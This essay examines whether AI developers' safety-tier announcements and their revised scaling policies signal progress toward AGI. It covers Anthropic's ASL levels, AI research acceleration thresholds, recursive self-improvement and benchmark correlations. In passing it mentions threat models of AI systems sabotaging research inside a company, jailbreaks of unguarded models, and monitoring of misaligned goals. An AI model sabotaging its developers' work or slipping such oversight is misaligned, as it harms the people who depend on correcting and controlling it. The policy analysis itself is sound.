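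Alexander thinks all three versions are false. Company leaders gave the same warnings before they had AI companies, and researchers with nothing to sell are worried too. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers, mostly academics, in which over half put the chance of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 10% or more. This is good evidence that the fear is sincere, but it is less useful for judging a particular announcement, because the researchers were not assessing Claude Opus 4 or Astra, and an executive who sincerely fears AI can still time a warning for convenience.

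The warnings have not clearly helped the companies, either. *Anthropic's AI safety paradox* (Stan, 2026) follows Anthropic over six months, from a 19,000-word warning essay to what the article calls a White House shutdown. The United States also put export controls on the Mythos and Fable models, and lifted them after Anthropic added safeguards. If Anthropic was trying to win the government's favour, it did so badly, though that does not rule out the motive. By September, ABC News was asking in *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) what both companies stood to gain.

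The hype charge is weakest where outsiders can check the capability. Walden (2026), in *Former national cyber director*, argued that Mythos could hack nearly anything and that the country was not ready. Sceptics can more plausibly suspect exaggeration in the biological tiers, because nobody can test those capabilities as directly as hacking.

### Safeguards and promises that changed

Safety advocates can point to changes in the policies. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the list of thieves that its ASL-3 security standard was meant to stop. The standard had already excluded "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning very capable employees working for a foreign government. The change also excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Eight days later, Anthropic activated ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4.

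In the policy's changelog, Anthropic argued that neither of the dangers behind ASL-3 called for protection against these people. The weapons threat involved large numbers of users gaining access to an unguarded model, which was more likely through a universal jailbreak than through theft. Few employees could steal the weights anyway. The AI research threat mostly concerned sabotage by AI systems inside the company, which would not require theft. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic called the change a "minor revision" to a footnote.

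The argument is reasonable for amateurs who want a weapon, since they are unlikely to have a stolen model. It is weaker if somebody steals the weights for another purpose and the weights then spread, or if outside hackers get in through an employee's account. It also does not explain the timing. Anthropic may have found shortly before launch that it could not meet the old standard, or it may have been clarifying a standard it was about to apply for the first time. In either case, a forecaster can learn almost nothing about AGI from the change, because it altered the protections behind the label and did not change the assessment of Opus 4.

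*Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* (Lovely, 2025) found another broken promise, which has more to do with capability. In 2023, Anthropic committed to defining ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, including tests that would give warning of ASL-4. When it activated ASL-3, it had published broad capability thresholds for ASL-4 but not the detailed tests. A spokesperson told Lovely that the 2023 policy was outdated, and disputed that the company could change its commitments at any time, since the board has to approve revisions. In March 2025, Anthropic had argued that thresholds do not naturally come in discrete levels, so defining each level in advance would add needless complexity. That may well be true, but outsiders were left with no published tests against which to check the company's finding that Opus 4 did not need ASL-4.

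### The February 2026 rewrite

Anthropic made its largest change on 24 February 2026, when it removed its promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Most readers had understood this as a promise to pause if necessary, and Semafor reported that Anthropic had dropped its pledge. The company also moved protection against governments stealing model weights from its own commitments to its recommendations for the whole industry. It also replaced an AI research threshold, two weeks after saying that it was increasingly hard to rule out having crossed it.

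Anthropic justified the change as a response to a collective action problem. It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for. A footnote in the May 2025 version of its earlier policy already allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if a competitor passed a threshold without equivalent protections, provided that Anthropic acknowledged the overall risk and pressed the US government to act.

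Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defended it in a post. According to Williams and Freund, he acknowledged that giving up the implied promise to pause was the biggest change, and argued that the most demanding level of security was not currently possible. Part of the case for the rewrite was that the old policy discouraged honest findings, because declaring that a model had reached a higher threshold could have forced Anthropic to adopt very costly safeguards or stop development. Anthropic's new Risk Reports do not automatically block a release, which Karnofsky counts as an advantage because staff can describe a risk candidly without halting the company's work.

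Williams and Freund, who had already thought a pause unlikely, at first disliked losing the pause commitment but came to think that admitting a constraint is better than retaining a promise the company would not fulfill. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, was much less satisfied. He called the new policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", and objected that a company that only has to convince itself that its safety argument is strong can always do so if the release matters enough.

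In the July 2026 version, Anthropic still promises to hold back a highly capable model if the company has a clear lead and cannot yet argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk. It also promises to do so if all its relevant competitors have strong safety measures and it has not matched them. But Mowshowitz had pointed out in his review of the February version, which made similar promises, that it did not cover the most likely situation, in which a strong competitor has worse safety measures.

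By August, Mowshowitz was writing in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he took such documents seriously but "no longer" literally, "in either direction". If a model technically crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, he expects the company to change the threshold or find another way around it. He also expects the company to treat an obviously dangerous model as having crossed a threshold even if it technically falls short. Anthropic had by then revised its threshold for novel biological weapons to focus on whether a model can replace scarce experts, which it said better matched the threat it was worried about. Mowshowitz considered that a reasonable main scenario but worried about ignoring the other routes. He still thought Anthropic and OpenAI had mostly made good release decisions, and his complaint was about relying on the written rules to predict those decisions.

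### Incentives in both directions

Karnofsky's argument makes it harder to treat announcements as evidence of capability. When reaching a higher tier could force a company to pause, it had little reason to announce one for publicity and a strong reason to find that its model fell short. An announcement would therefore have been fairly credible, but the lack of one would have revealed little about the model. Once the penalty is smaller, the company has less reason to hide a capability and more freedom to announce one for publicity.

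Anthropic's November 2026 statement about AI research belongs to the second period. The company made it to prospective investors, who might welcome faster progress, and under a policy that no longer automatically required a pause. This doesn't show that the statement was false. Eight days later, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) publicised an open letter objecting that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI "yet races to build it first". The signatories distrusted the company's safety branding, but their objection makes most sense if Anthropic is serious about building such a system.

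The wording of a policy can also hide a capability completely. Williams and Freund note that the February rewrite removed references to cyber operations, which Anthropic had been assessing but had never made a formal category. Less than two months later, Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability. Anthropic had no tier for hacking, so someone who tracked only formal tiers would have missed one of the company's most important warnings of the year. OpenAI has hacking tiers and could give Astra a label, while Mythos Preview got no such label because of how Anthropic had written its policy.

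The lack of an announcement is also weak evidence that a company has no more capable model internally. In its August report, Anthropic disclosed an internal model that was somewhat more capable than Claude Mythos 5 and that it did not plan to release. Mowshowitz suggests several possible reasons, including that the company had specialised the model for internal work or thought it too dangerous to release. The model had no launch or system card, so without the report the public might not have known about it.

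### Announcements that cost something

One way to distinguish sincere warnings from publicity is to ask what the company gave up. A company is less likely to issue a warning it does not believe if doing so delays a product or keeps customers away from it.

The 2025 announcements do poorly on this test because neither Anthropic nor OpenAI gave up a launch. The safeguards took work to build and may have annoyed some customers by blocking harmless requests, but those are small sacrifices. The companies may still have been sincere, since good preparation would also have kept the sacrifices small.

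Mythos Preview is stronger evidence. Small reports that Anthropic limited access to about 40 chosen companies, and so gave up sales to everyone else for a time. Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* reports that Anthropic also offered participants $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security work. These figures overstate the sacrifice. Credits cost a company less than their list price, and the launch partners included Apple, Google and Microsoft, which any AI company would like as customers. Limiting access can also be good advertising. Still, a company that wanted only publicity could have issued the warning and sold the model anyway.

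OpenAI's treatment of Astra falls in between. Pausing some internal work and limiting the first release did cost the company something, but probably little compared with the product's value, since the first organisations had the model within four weeks of the initial warning. The Hugging Face breach also gave OpenAI another reason to be seen taking care.

A costly announcement is better evidence of what a company believes than of whether it is right. A developer can sincerely overestimate a danger, and a very severe danger can justify a large cost even when the developer thinks it unlikely. Platformer reports that Mythos's hacking ability came from general improvements and not from specialised cyber training. If so, the announcement that cost Anthropic the most was also evidence of broader ability, even though it came without a tier.

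## The view that only the AI research tiers bear on AGI timelines

People who hold the fourth view watch only the AI research tiers, because a model that speeds up AI research might make the next model, and every later ability, arrive sooner. They set aside the weapons and hacking tiers because a model that gets better at virology or hacking may show how capable current AI is, but does not make the next model arrive any sooner.

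Suppose a forecaster believes that AGI is six years away at the recent pace of progress. News that a model can help a science graduate make a known weapon should change that estimate only if the forecaster had underestimated current models. But if the pace of progress doubles and stays doubled, the remaining progress will take three years instead of six, even if current models are exactly as capable as the forecaster thought.

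### The argument from feedback

AI models improve through more computing power and better methods. When models do some of the research into those methods, each generation can help build the next, and a better generation can help more. Anthropic gives this as one reason for concentrating on AI research. Its policy covers automated research in any field where sudden progress could threaten international security, including energy, robotics and weapons development, but for now Anthropic evaluates only AI research, which suits AI's current strengths and is easier to assess. Faster AI research could also make all the other threats in the policy develop very quickly.

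The extreme case is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design, build and train their own successors without people directing each step. In June 2026, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic argued that the company was heading toward it, though AI had not yet reached full self-improvement, according to Fortune (2026). They wrote that Claude produced more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase, and that engineers shipped about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025.

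OpenAI also treats this ability as central. Its *Building standards for the next phase of AI* (September 2026) names an automated AI researcher as part of the company's first goal, along with ways for people to remain in the self-improvement loop. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed that legislation include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

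Progress may not accelerate even if AI speeds up AI research. Suppose each generation of models makes research twice as fast as the generation before. If every generation takes the same amount of research to build, a gap of 12 months between generations shrinks to six, then three, and any number of generations would fit into two years. But if ideas get harder to find and each generation takes twice as much research as the last, the gap stays at 12 months. If the research needed more than doubles each time, progress slows despite the help from AI.

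### What Anthropic's threshold requires

Anthropic's AI research threshold is met if models could replace all the company's researchers at a limited cost, or if the rate of progress doubles. Under the July 2026 policy, the new rate must be twice what the company would expect without significant help from AI, and twice the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three model generations. Automation, rather than more staff, more computing power or a general rise in productivity, must plausibly account for much of the change, and the trend must look likely to bring further acceleration.

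The doubling route matters because research could speed up a great deal before AI can replace every researcher. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, criticised Anthropic's February 2026 risk report for missing this possibility.

In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings a ninefold gain by tripling computing power and making methods three times as efficient. These gains multiply from one year to the next, so fitting two normal years of progress into one takes an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

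Doubling researchers' productivity would fall well short of the threshold. Suppose, in the same example, that AI makes every researcher twice as productive while the company buys chips at the usual rate. In the best case, methods improve by two years' worth in one year, or ninefold. Combined with three times the computing power, that gives a 27-fold scale-up, about a third of what the threshold requires. To reach the threshold, the company would need three normal years of improvement in methods in one year. Even the best case is optimistic, because researchers tend to find the easiest ideas first and the extra experiments need chips. For the same reasons, an eightfold rise in the amount of code does not show that progress has doubled.

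### How the definition changed

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, had a threshold for autonomous replication and adaptation but none for AI research. Autonomous replication and adaptation roughly means that a model can copy itself, obtain resources and keep running without human help. Reaching that threshold would have triggered stronger safeguards automatically. In October 2024, Anthropic turned it into a "checkpoint" that leads only to more testing and faster preparation. The company explained that it had wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats, and that it no longer believed these abilities called for ASL-3 at the levels it had first considered. After this change, a model could reach the old threshold without any tier announcement.

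In the same revision, Anthropic added a threshold for AI that can significantly advance AI development. It worried that progress could outpace its ability to evaluate new risks, and thought the threshold might also give early warning of automated research in other fields. In March 2025, Anthropic split this threshold in two. The lower one required a model to fully automate entry-level AI research, and the higher one required a dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling. The company found it hard to rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached the lower threshold.

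The February 2026 rewrite replaced both with a single test. Anthropic would consider the threshold met once it determined that a model could produce two years of progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, in one year. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the rate of progress or researchers' productivity. In April, the company chose the rate of progress and introduced the two routes. It called the revision minor on its updates page, but acknowledged "some substantive changes" in the policy's changelog. For a forecaster, the most important change is that the February test was about what a model could do, whereas the doubling route is about the pace of progress that Anthropic observes or expects.

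In April, Anthropic compared the pace of progress only with the pace it would expect without AI. The July revision added a comparison with past progress. Suppose progress had been ninefold a year, a chip shortage would have cut it to threefold, and help from AI kept it at ninefold. Nine is three squared, so AI would have doubled the rate by the April standard, even though progress had not sped up. Anthropic decided that this should not count, because the trend might simply continue without accelerating. Under the July standard, progress in this example would have to reach 81-fold a year. The revision also requires that the trend "seems likely to lead" to greater acceleration, whereas the April wording required only that it "could lead" there.

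Anthropic wrote that it wanted the threshold to capture "the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement", and admitted that this had proved difficult to define. Zvi Mowshowitz found the new wording harder to parse but acceptable. The July threshold is harder to meet than the April one, so a determination that it has been met is stronger evidence that progress has sped up.

### Which definitions come close to AGI

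The other two companies also mix tests of what AI can do with tests of how fast research is going. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework sets the High tier for AI self-improvement at a model that helps each OpenAI researcher as much as a capable mid-career research engineer would, relative to a 2024 baseline. A model is Critical if it is equivalent to a superhuman research scientist, or if it lets OpenAI make a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and sustain that pace for several months.

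Google DeepMind's 2025 framework has one Critical Capability Level for AI that has substantially accelerated AI progress from earlier rates. Another is for AI that could fully automate the work of any Google team trying to improve AI, at roughly comparable cost. OpenAI's definitions may soon change, since *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company thinks its framework no longer fits the systems it is building.

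| Definition | What it describes | How close to AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: replace all research scientists and engineers | What models can do | Close, for research work |
| Anthropic: double the rate of progress | Observed or expected pace | No direct link |
| Anthropic, 2025–26: automate entry-level AI research | What a model can do | Partway |
| OpenAI High: a mid-career engineer's help for every researcher | How much a model helps people | Well short |
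| OpenAI Critical: superhuman research scientist | What a model can do | Close, and beyond it in research |
| OpenAI Critical: a generation of progress in a fifth of the time | Observed pace | No direct link |
| Google DeepMind: substantially faster AI progress | Observed pace | No direct link |
| Google DeepMind: automate any AI research team | What a model can do | Close, for research work |

The definitions based on replacing researchers come closest to describing AGI. Research staff choose problems, plan months of work, write code, interpret confusing results and persuade colleagues. An AI system that could do all of this would probably be good at much other office work, though it might still be worse than people at teaching or running a business. Because of the cost limits, a system could match every researcher and still fall below the threshold if it was too expensive to run.

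Readers can learn much less about any particular model from the definitions based on pace. The same model might double the rate of progress at a company with plenty of chips and good internal tools, and barely change it at another. Anthropic can also meet its doubling condition based on a forecast, as it did in November 2026. Such an announcement may be a good reason to predict an earlier date for AGI, but anyone predicting that date still has to estimate separately how much progress remains.

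### How much acceleration forecasters expected

METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) reports a survey by METR and the Forecasting Research Institute on how much automated research would change forecasts. They surveyed 8 people with experience in forecasting AI, whom they called experts, and 10 superforecasters, who have excellent records on general questions.

The main question was whether, in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute would grow by at least as large a factor as it did in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. That would be three times the earlier pace, which is a harder test than Anthropic's doubling. At the ninefold annual baseline in Anthropic's example, effective compute would have to grow 729-fold (9 × 9 × 9) each year. The median probability was 20% among experts and 8% among superforecasters. Both groups thought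 that methods for improving models after their initial training were the most likely part to accelerate, and that computing power was unlikely to grow much faster.

The forecasters then said how their answers would change if AI passed various tests. If AI did better than human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the superforecasters' median rose to 18%, while the experts' barely changed, at 20.5%. Neither group thought that beating people on a set of day-long research tasks would be very informative, since many already expected AI to do that by 2027. The surveyed experts thought a threefold acceleration would be more likely than not if a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, though some superforecasters remained much more sceptical. That condition resembles Anthropic's replacement route, so an announcement under that route might have changed these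 experts' forecasts far more than another good test result.

The experts generally assumed that a threefold acceleration would imply AGI, but the superforecasters were split on this. The experts also gave each of several extreme events, such as global energy use doubling or halving within a year, a median probability above 18%, while the superforecasters gave each less than 0.5%. The gap remained even when both groups assumed a threefold or tenfold acceleration, so people who agree that AI has sped up research could still disagree widely about how likely such events are.

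The survey was a pilot with only 18 people, and on several questions their answers differed by a factor of hundreds or more. It is also more than a year old. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR has since estimated that capabilities at Anthropic are improving about twice as fast as before. The 2025 probabilities are therefore a poor guide to what forecasters think now, but the survey is still useful for showing which kinds of evidence would change their minds.

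### Chips, experiments and research code

The main objection to the feedback argument is that research needs experiments as well as researchers, and experiments take time and use chips that a company can't obtain just by having more AI workers. Suppose that thinking and coding take up 60% of a research project and waiting for experiments takes the other 40%. AI that made the thinking and coding instantaneous would finish projects only two and a half times as fast. That would more than double the pace of research, but it wouldn't triple it or reach OpenAI's fivefold standard.

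Better researchers could ease this limit by choosing more informative experiments or running smaller ones. Mowshowitz reports that METR observed no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns at Anthropic that would prevent further acceleration. This is good evidence that the limit has not taken effect yet, but weaker evidence about much higher speeds, because a chip shortage that hardly matters when research goes twice as fast could matter a great deal when it goes five times as fast.

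Another objection is that AI might become excellent at AI research and remain mediocre elsewhere. Coding and improving models are easier skills to train than managing people or negotiating a contract, because developers can check automatically whether code runs or a model's score improves. One participant in the pilot survey doubted that even the research tests covered novelty and open-ended planning, which seemed important for accelerating the field. Anthropic says it tests AI research before other fields because it probably suits AI's current strengths. This suggests that a model could cross this threshold well before AI could accelerate energy or robotics to the same degree.

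Supporters of the feedback argument can accept that a system good only at AI research would not be AGI, because it could still help researchers find the methods that produce AGI. Faster AI research could quickly supply the skills it lacked if they mainly required better algorithms. If they required years of data from hospitals, factories or classrooms, progress toward AGI would speed up much less than AI research did.

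## Whether the AI Safety Level numbers form a scale of intelligence

Anthropic took the numbering of its AI Safety Levels from laboratory safety, where a higher number means stricter precautions. Forecasters who want to know how far AI has come, rather than how fast it is moving, may instead read the numbers as positions on a scale of intelligence. Claude models were at ASL-2 in 2023 and reached ASL-3 in 2025, so these forecasters may ask when the models will reach ASL-4 and which level counts as AGI.

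### The biosafety levels behind the scheme

In its first policy, from September 2023, Anthropic wrote that it had modelled its levels "loosely" on the US government's biosafety levels (BSLs), which run from 1 to 4. Each level is a set of precautions for a laboratory. A chart from North Dakota State University lists the precautions for BSL-4. Staff change clothes before entering, shower on the way out and decontaminate everything that leaves. They work with microbes in fully enclosed cabinets, or in more open ones while wearing full-body suits with their own air supply. The laboratory is in a separate building or an isolated zone.

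Microbes have a separate classification, the risk group, which reflects how much harm they can do. St. Olaf College's safety guide, *Risk Groups*, says biosafety levels "correlate with but do not equate to" risk groups. The 2020 edition of the World Health Organization's *Laboratory biosafety manual* says earlier editions led to a common "misconception" that a microbe's risk group directly corresponds to a laboratory's biosafety level.

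The risk from the same microbe also varies with what people do with it and how competent they are. A vial of blood containing Ebola virus endangers nobody until someone comes into contact with the blood. Research on a microbe is more dangerous where the disease is absent than where it is already common, and more dangerous if doctors nearby have no treatment. Neither classification ranks microbes by anything like ability, and a virus that needs BSL-4 is not a more advanced organism than one that needs BSL-2.

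Biosafety levels are also sometimes assigned as a precaution. According to the NDSU chart, close relatives of microbes that require BSL-4 are themselves assigned to BSL-4 until there is enough data to reassign them. A laboratory may therefore use its strictest precautions for a microbe that turns out to need much weaker ones.

WHO had already moved away from numbered biosafety levels when Anthropic borrowed them. ABSA's *Summary of Changes to the World Health Organization Laboratory Biosafety Manual* notes that the 2020 edition covers BSL-2 and BSL-3 topics as "heightened control measures" and BSL-4 as "maximum containment measures". WHO now wants laboratories to assess each case separately.

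### Why readers see a ladder

Anthropic's first policy encouraged people to read the levels as a ranking of models. The main table described each level first by what models could do, and the text classified Claude 2 as ASL-2. Anthropic also wrote that ASL-3 was meant to characterise a model's "underlying knowledge and abilities", whether or not its training made it refuse dangerous requests. But Anthropic explained in a footnote that "ASL" mainly meant a set of safety measures and that calling a model "ASL-3" was a convenient shorthand.

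The higher levels sounded even more like stages of intelligence. Anthropic initially guessed that an ASL-4 system would be more capable than the best humans in some key areas of concern, though not in every area. It thought that systems that could fully automate scientific research might belong above ASL-4.

ASL-1, the lowest level, fits poorly with the idea that the numbers form a scale of intelligence. Anthropic's two examples of ASL-1 were a language model from 2018 and a system trained only to play chess. The chess system might beat every human player, but it is ASL-1 because nobody could cause a catastrophe with it.

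A model could also move down a level without becoming less intelligent. Anthropic defined the levels by how much risk a model added beyond what people could already do without advanced AI. If defences against biological attacks improved, or dangerous information became easier to find elsewhere, an unchanged model that had needed ASL-3 might later need only ASL-2.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the levels as a sequence of increasingly powerful models in a 2024 interview, Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*. Weeks earlier, Anthropic had redefined "AI Safety Level" to mean safeguards. Amodei put Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, at ASL-1 and the models of the time at ASL-2. ASL-3 models would make people outside governments more dangerous. ASL-4 models could make states that already had expertise more dangerous, or become the main source of the danger themselves.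 ASL-5 models could "exceed humanity in their ability to do any of these tasks".

"These tasks" were the dangerous ones he had been discussing, including weapons development and autonomous AI research, though out of context the remark sounds like a definition of superintelligence. An AI that surpassed humanity at AI research would still probably meet many definitions of AGI, so the top of his list comes close to AGI. The middle levels depend mostly on who could do harm with the model's help, which is a poor guide to how close a model is to the top.

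Earlier in the interview, Amodei had described a different sequence, in which models went from the level of a high school student to an undergraduate and then toward a PhD. He thought extending this trend suggested very powerful AI by 2026 or 2027. A listener could easily mistake the two sequences for one, especially since Amodei also said he would not be surprised to see ASL-3 in 2025.

The same confusion came up in 2025 in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. The council's president, Mike Froman, noted that AI was at level two and asked, "at what level is it existential?" Amodei replied that the levels were an analogy to biosafety levels, which he described as "how dangerous various pathogens are". That description is closer to risk groups, which WHO had tried to stop people from confusing with biosafety levels. Amodei then explained ASL-2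 and ASL-3 but did not name an existential level.

Froman also asked whether AI could go back down after reaching level three, "or does it only get worse?" Amodei did not answer that part, though the 2023 policy would have allowed a return to a lower level. He described an ASL-3 model as one that could let an unskilled person do things that would otherwise require, for example, a PhD in virology. Here "PhD" referred to training that the model's user lacked, whereas in the podcast it had described the model's own skill.

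### How the meaning changed

In October 2024, Anthropic stopped using "ASL" for models and divided the safeguards into a Deployment Standard, against misuse, and a Security Standard, against theft. Reaching a capability threshold might require the company to raise only one of them. One model could therefore have ASL-3 security and ASL-2 deployment safeguards while another had the reverse, and neither would have the higher level overall.

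The numbering became more confusing in March 2025, when Anthropic gave its capability thresholds their own numbers. The table shows the safeguards for each threshold. "CBRN" stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

| Threshold | What the model could do | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN-3 | Help people with basic technical training make and use weapons | ASL-3 deployment and security |
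| CBRN-4 | Substantially help state weapons programmes that have experts | ASL-4 deployment and security (expected) |
| AI R&D-4 | Do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic | ASL-3 security, plus a written case on the risk from misaligned goals |
| AI R&D-5 | Dramatically speed up the growth of effective compute | At least ASL-4 security; a written case also expected |

A threshold numbered 4 thus led to ASL-4 safeguards for weapons but only to ASL-3 security for AI research. In the same revision, Anthropic wrote that thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels", which comes close to admitting that the numbers did not mark natural stages in AI development.

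Since February 2026, Anthropic has used the levels only for the protections on its existing models. For future models, it now prefers to describe the safety argument a developer should be able to make and which attackers that argument should cover, because it found lists of required controls "overly rigid". When it announced the change, Anthropic wrote that it could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 to be easy to comply with, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy. It had that option because the company alone decided what "ASL-4" meant.

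### Ordinal and interval scales

Numbers can put things in order without showing how far apart they are. Finishing places in a race form an ordinal scale. Second place is behind first, but the gap could be a tenth of a second or ten minutes. Degrees Celsius form an interval scale, on which the step from 10 to 20 is the same size as the step from 20 to 30. Only an interval scale lets people compare the sizes of steps, calculate an average rate of change or project a trend.

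The safeguards form an ordinal scale. In the 2023 policy, each level included everything required at the level below, so ASL-3 was stricter than ASL-2. The policy did not define the step from ASL-2 to ASL-3 as equal to the step from ASL-3 to ASL-4 in effort, danger or model ability.

The time between past levels can't reliably predict when models will reach later ones. Anthropic introduced the levels in September 2023, with Claude 2 at ASL-2, and activated ASL-3 in May 2025, 20 months later. At the same pace, ASL-4 would arrive in January 2027 and ASL-5 in September 2028, but this calculation assumes equal steps between levels, and the steps are unequal. The 20 months also began when Anthropic published a document, rather than when a model first needed ASL-2, and ended with a decision made under uncertainty. In addition, Anthropic has stopped defining the levels being forecast.

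The levels do not reliably rank models by intelligence. A model at a higher level will usually be more capable, but an excellent programming model that knows almost no biology might need weaker weapons safeguards than a mediocre model trained on specialist virology.

### Five Claude models under ASL-3 protections

The number can also stay the same while models improve a great deal. The table lists five Claude models released over about 17 months. The first two had ASL-3 protections. The last three are treated as able to help with known weapons, and Anthropic promises to "maintain or improve on" those protections for such models.

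| Model | Date | Anthropic's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | Could not rule out help with known weapons, but ruled out the need for ASL-4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | Below the threshold for automating entry-level AI research, but hard to rule out |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | Able to help with known weapons; short of the threshold for novel ones, with some uncertainty |
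| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | Treated as able to help with known weapons |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | October 2026 | Treated the same way, though small and fast |

At first, the unchanged number was somewhat informative. It meant that Anthropic still had enough doubt to keep the stronger protections but had not decided that a model needed ASL-4. It did not show how much models had improved within that range. Opus 4.6 would have had the same label whether it was slightly better than Opus 4 or close to needing ASL-4.

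After February 2026, the number could hardly rise, because Anthropic no longer planned to define a higher level. Under the July 2026 policy, if a model could replace the rare experts needed to develop a novel weapon, the company would apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider range of uses, without creating an ASL-4. The lack of an ASL-4 announcement is therefore not evidence of slow progress.

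AI research is the clearest case. Under the March 2025 policy, a dramatic acceleration of AI research would have required at least ASL-4 security. The July 2026 policy instead lists measures such as ambitious security research and closer monitoring of AI development inside the company, without giving them a level. So when Anthropic announced in November that it had met its AI research threshold, it had no higher ASL to activate, even though that threshold may matter more for AGI than any of its weapons designations.

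Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that it had been working to improve its ASL-3 protections since activating them. "ASL-3" therefore covered better models, and probably better safeguards, in late 2026 than in May 2025.

### What would make the numbers a real scale

To turn the levels into a scale of intelligence, Anthropic would have to choose one quantity to measure and leave out everything else that affects risk, such as society's defences and who has access to the model. It would also need to give every model comparable tests, including those nowhere near a threshold, and publish the scores. Anthropic chooses its tests as models change, which makes scores harder to compare over time.

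To form an interval scale, the levels would also need a unit. Effective compute, which the 2023 policy used, could have served as one. Anthropic planned to test models after every fourfold increase in effective compute and to set its warning thresholds at one-sixth of the level where danger would begin. If danger began at 600 units, the threshold would be 100. A model just under the threshold, at 99 units, would be tested again at 396, still below 600.

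Anthropic could not make this work reliably. It never stated how many fourfold steps separated ASL-2 from ASL-3, and wrote in 2023 that it was unclear how much scaling would create a significant risk of catastrophe. In its review of the policy's first year, Anthropic admitted that its tests in one domain had not been explicitly designed to establish the sixfold margin. It then dropped the margin because the science of evaluation was not mature enough to determine how far a model was from a threshold. Without a way to measure the distance to one threshold, the company could not have spaced several evenly.

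Levels set at equal multiples of effective compute would still measure what went into a model, and equal increases in compute may not bring equal gains in ability. A scale based on the work models can do, such as the length of the tasks they can complete, would be closer to what people mean by AGI. But it would be a poor guide to safeguards, since it would rank the brilliant programming model above the mediocre virology model. Anthropic would still need a separate system to choose each model's safeguards, much as laboratories classify microbes by risk group and then choose precautions separately.

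## Whether dangerous capabilities rise together with general ability

AI models have tended to get better at programming and virology together, although it is easy to imagine a model that programs very well and knows almost no virology. If a model's dangerous abilities follow from its general ability, a company announcing that its model has crossed into a higher tier has also indirectly reported general progress. But if the two often develop separately, the crossing may mostly reflect what the developer trained the model to do.

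### Correlations between tests

The most direct statistical evidence is from 2024, though the models studied are now very old. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined whether common safety tests really measure general ability. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 general benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common-sense reasoning. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of scores that varied most across the models. This sum accounted for about 71% of the variation, and they used it as each model's general capabilities score.

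The study compared this ranking of the models with a ranking by knowledge relevant to weapons and hacking, measured by the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy test. A correlation of 100% would mean the two rankings were identical. The published figures are negative because the study scored safety rather than danger, and the table reverses their sign.

| Hazardous knowledge | Correlation with general capabilities score | Correlation with training compute |
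|---|---|---|
| Biology | 87.5% | 91.1% |
| Chemistry | 81.1% | 83.0% |
| Cybersecurity | 86.0% | 85.7% |

These figures are high. For comparison, scores on the math sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams, correlate at 81.5%. The method does not find a high correlation for every measure, since more capable models were no better at resisting jailbreaks and, if anything, were slightly worse.

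Newer analyses show the same pattern among general benchmarks. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for pairs from the same category, such as two coding tests, and only a little lower, at 0.68, for pairs from different categories.

The idea behind this work comes from psychology. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) points out that psychologists use "general intelligence" to describe correlations between abilities, rather than how many abilities someone has. By that definition, the high correlations are a kind of evidence about generality, though they do not show how a model compares with people.

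Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examined how much of the variation in benchmark scores general capability leaves unexplained. The first component, general capability, accounted for about half the variation. The second was only borderline significant, and models scored higher on it if they were good at working through tasks with tools but worse at vision and advanced mathematics. A colleague of the analyst saw this pattern and said, "it's Claude". Anthropic had concentrated on coding and tool use, and this had not also made its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

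The analysis offers two explanations for the large first component. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability drives performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and rise together only because customers want all of them and developers pay to train each one. Benchmark scores would look much the same in either world. The author thought the Claude component was slight evidence for the contingent explanation.

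In a deep world, a model that reached the threshold for a weapons tier would almost have to be generally capable. In a contingent world, developers have little commercial reason to train models on weapons, so biological ability might lag behind coding, or depend on how much virology a developer had included for medical customers.

### Why a correlation cannot locate a threshold

A correlation between rankings measures how closely the order of models on one test matches their order on another, but not how high they score. Suppose five models score 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 on a biology test, in the same order as their general ability. The correlation is perfect, but no model reaches a threshold of 80. If every score were 40 points higher, two models would reach it and the correlation would be the same.

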